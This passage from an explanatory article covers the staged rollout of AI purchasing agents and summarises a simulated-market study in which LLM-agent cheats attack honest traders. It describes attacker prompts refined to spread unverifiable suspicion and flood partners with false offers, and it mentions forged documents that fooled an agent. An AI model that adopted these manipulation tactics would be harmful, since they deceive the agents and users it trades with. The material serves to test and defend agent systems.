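| 2 | $50 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | $500 | 15,000 | 0.02% |

If the agent fails in 5% of trades, it will lose about $150 in the first stage, and the developer can stop there. If the developer had started with the third stage, the same agent would have lost about $375,000. An agent that passes the first stage could still fail in up to 0.5% of trades, so the expected loss in the second stage is probably no more than $750 (3,000 × 0.005 × $50).

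The arithmetic assumes that attacks are equally common at every stage, which is doubtful. Scammers may ignore an agent that can spend only $5 and target it once it can spend $500, much as hunters left the Saudi gazelles alone for the first few years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The developer could make the early stages more informative by paying outside testers as much for a successful attack on a $5 agent as a scammer would gain from attacking a $500 one.

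The developer should also check a random sample of the purchases for failures, since a user may not complain about losing $5. It helps to decide in advance how many failures will stop the release, because a company that has already announced the next stage will be tempted to explain them away.

### Keeping the protection

The alternative is to leave the agent somewhat naive and protect it permanently, like an animal behind a fence. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested several kinds of protection in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods without handing over its own.

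Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 traders that always cheated, in three groups. They ran the market once without any formal protection and once with each of seven kinds. These are some of the results:

| Protection | Honest agents' average total benefit | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | 8,330 |
| None, only messages between agents | 1,209 | 12,563 |
| Contracts with penalties | 1,130 | 2,717 |

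Two agents could hand their trade to a neutral mediator, which made sure both sides delivered. The mediator charged nothing, and agents used it for 58% of trades. Honest agents did better with mediation than with any other protection.

Contracts did worse than no protection. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and many refused because they might have to pay the penalty. Even so, traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due. A defence can therefore discourage honest trade by being tedious to use, even if no agent is especially suspicious. However, the number of trades is a poor measure of this, since the unprotected market had the most trades but not the most benefit.

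Ng and Shen then tried to defeat mediation. They replaced the simple cheats with agents running on the same model and rewrote those agents' instructions six times, using what they learned from each attempt. The most effective version spread suspicion between honest partners with claims they could not check and flooded them with offers it did not mean to honour. This reduced the honest agents' benefit by 13.3%, to 1,350. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived.

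The market survived, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. Their first attack appeared to increase the honest agents' benefit by 14%. They think the attackers accidentally made more trade possible, but both this gain and the 13.3% loss could be due to chance. They define a robust mechanism as one that does better than an unprotected market under the same attack, but they tested the improved attackers only with mediation.

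The mediator could guarantee delivery because it was part of the simulation. A real mediator would need to hold the goods or the money, charge for its work and resist forged documents, which fooled the second agent in Project Vend's newsroom trial. Units of each good were also identical, so the mediator never had to judge whether a seller had described an item honestly, as it would with a used car.
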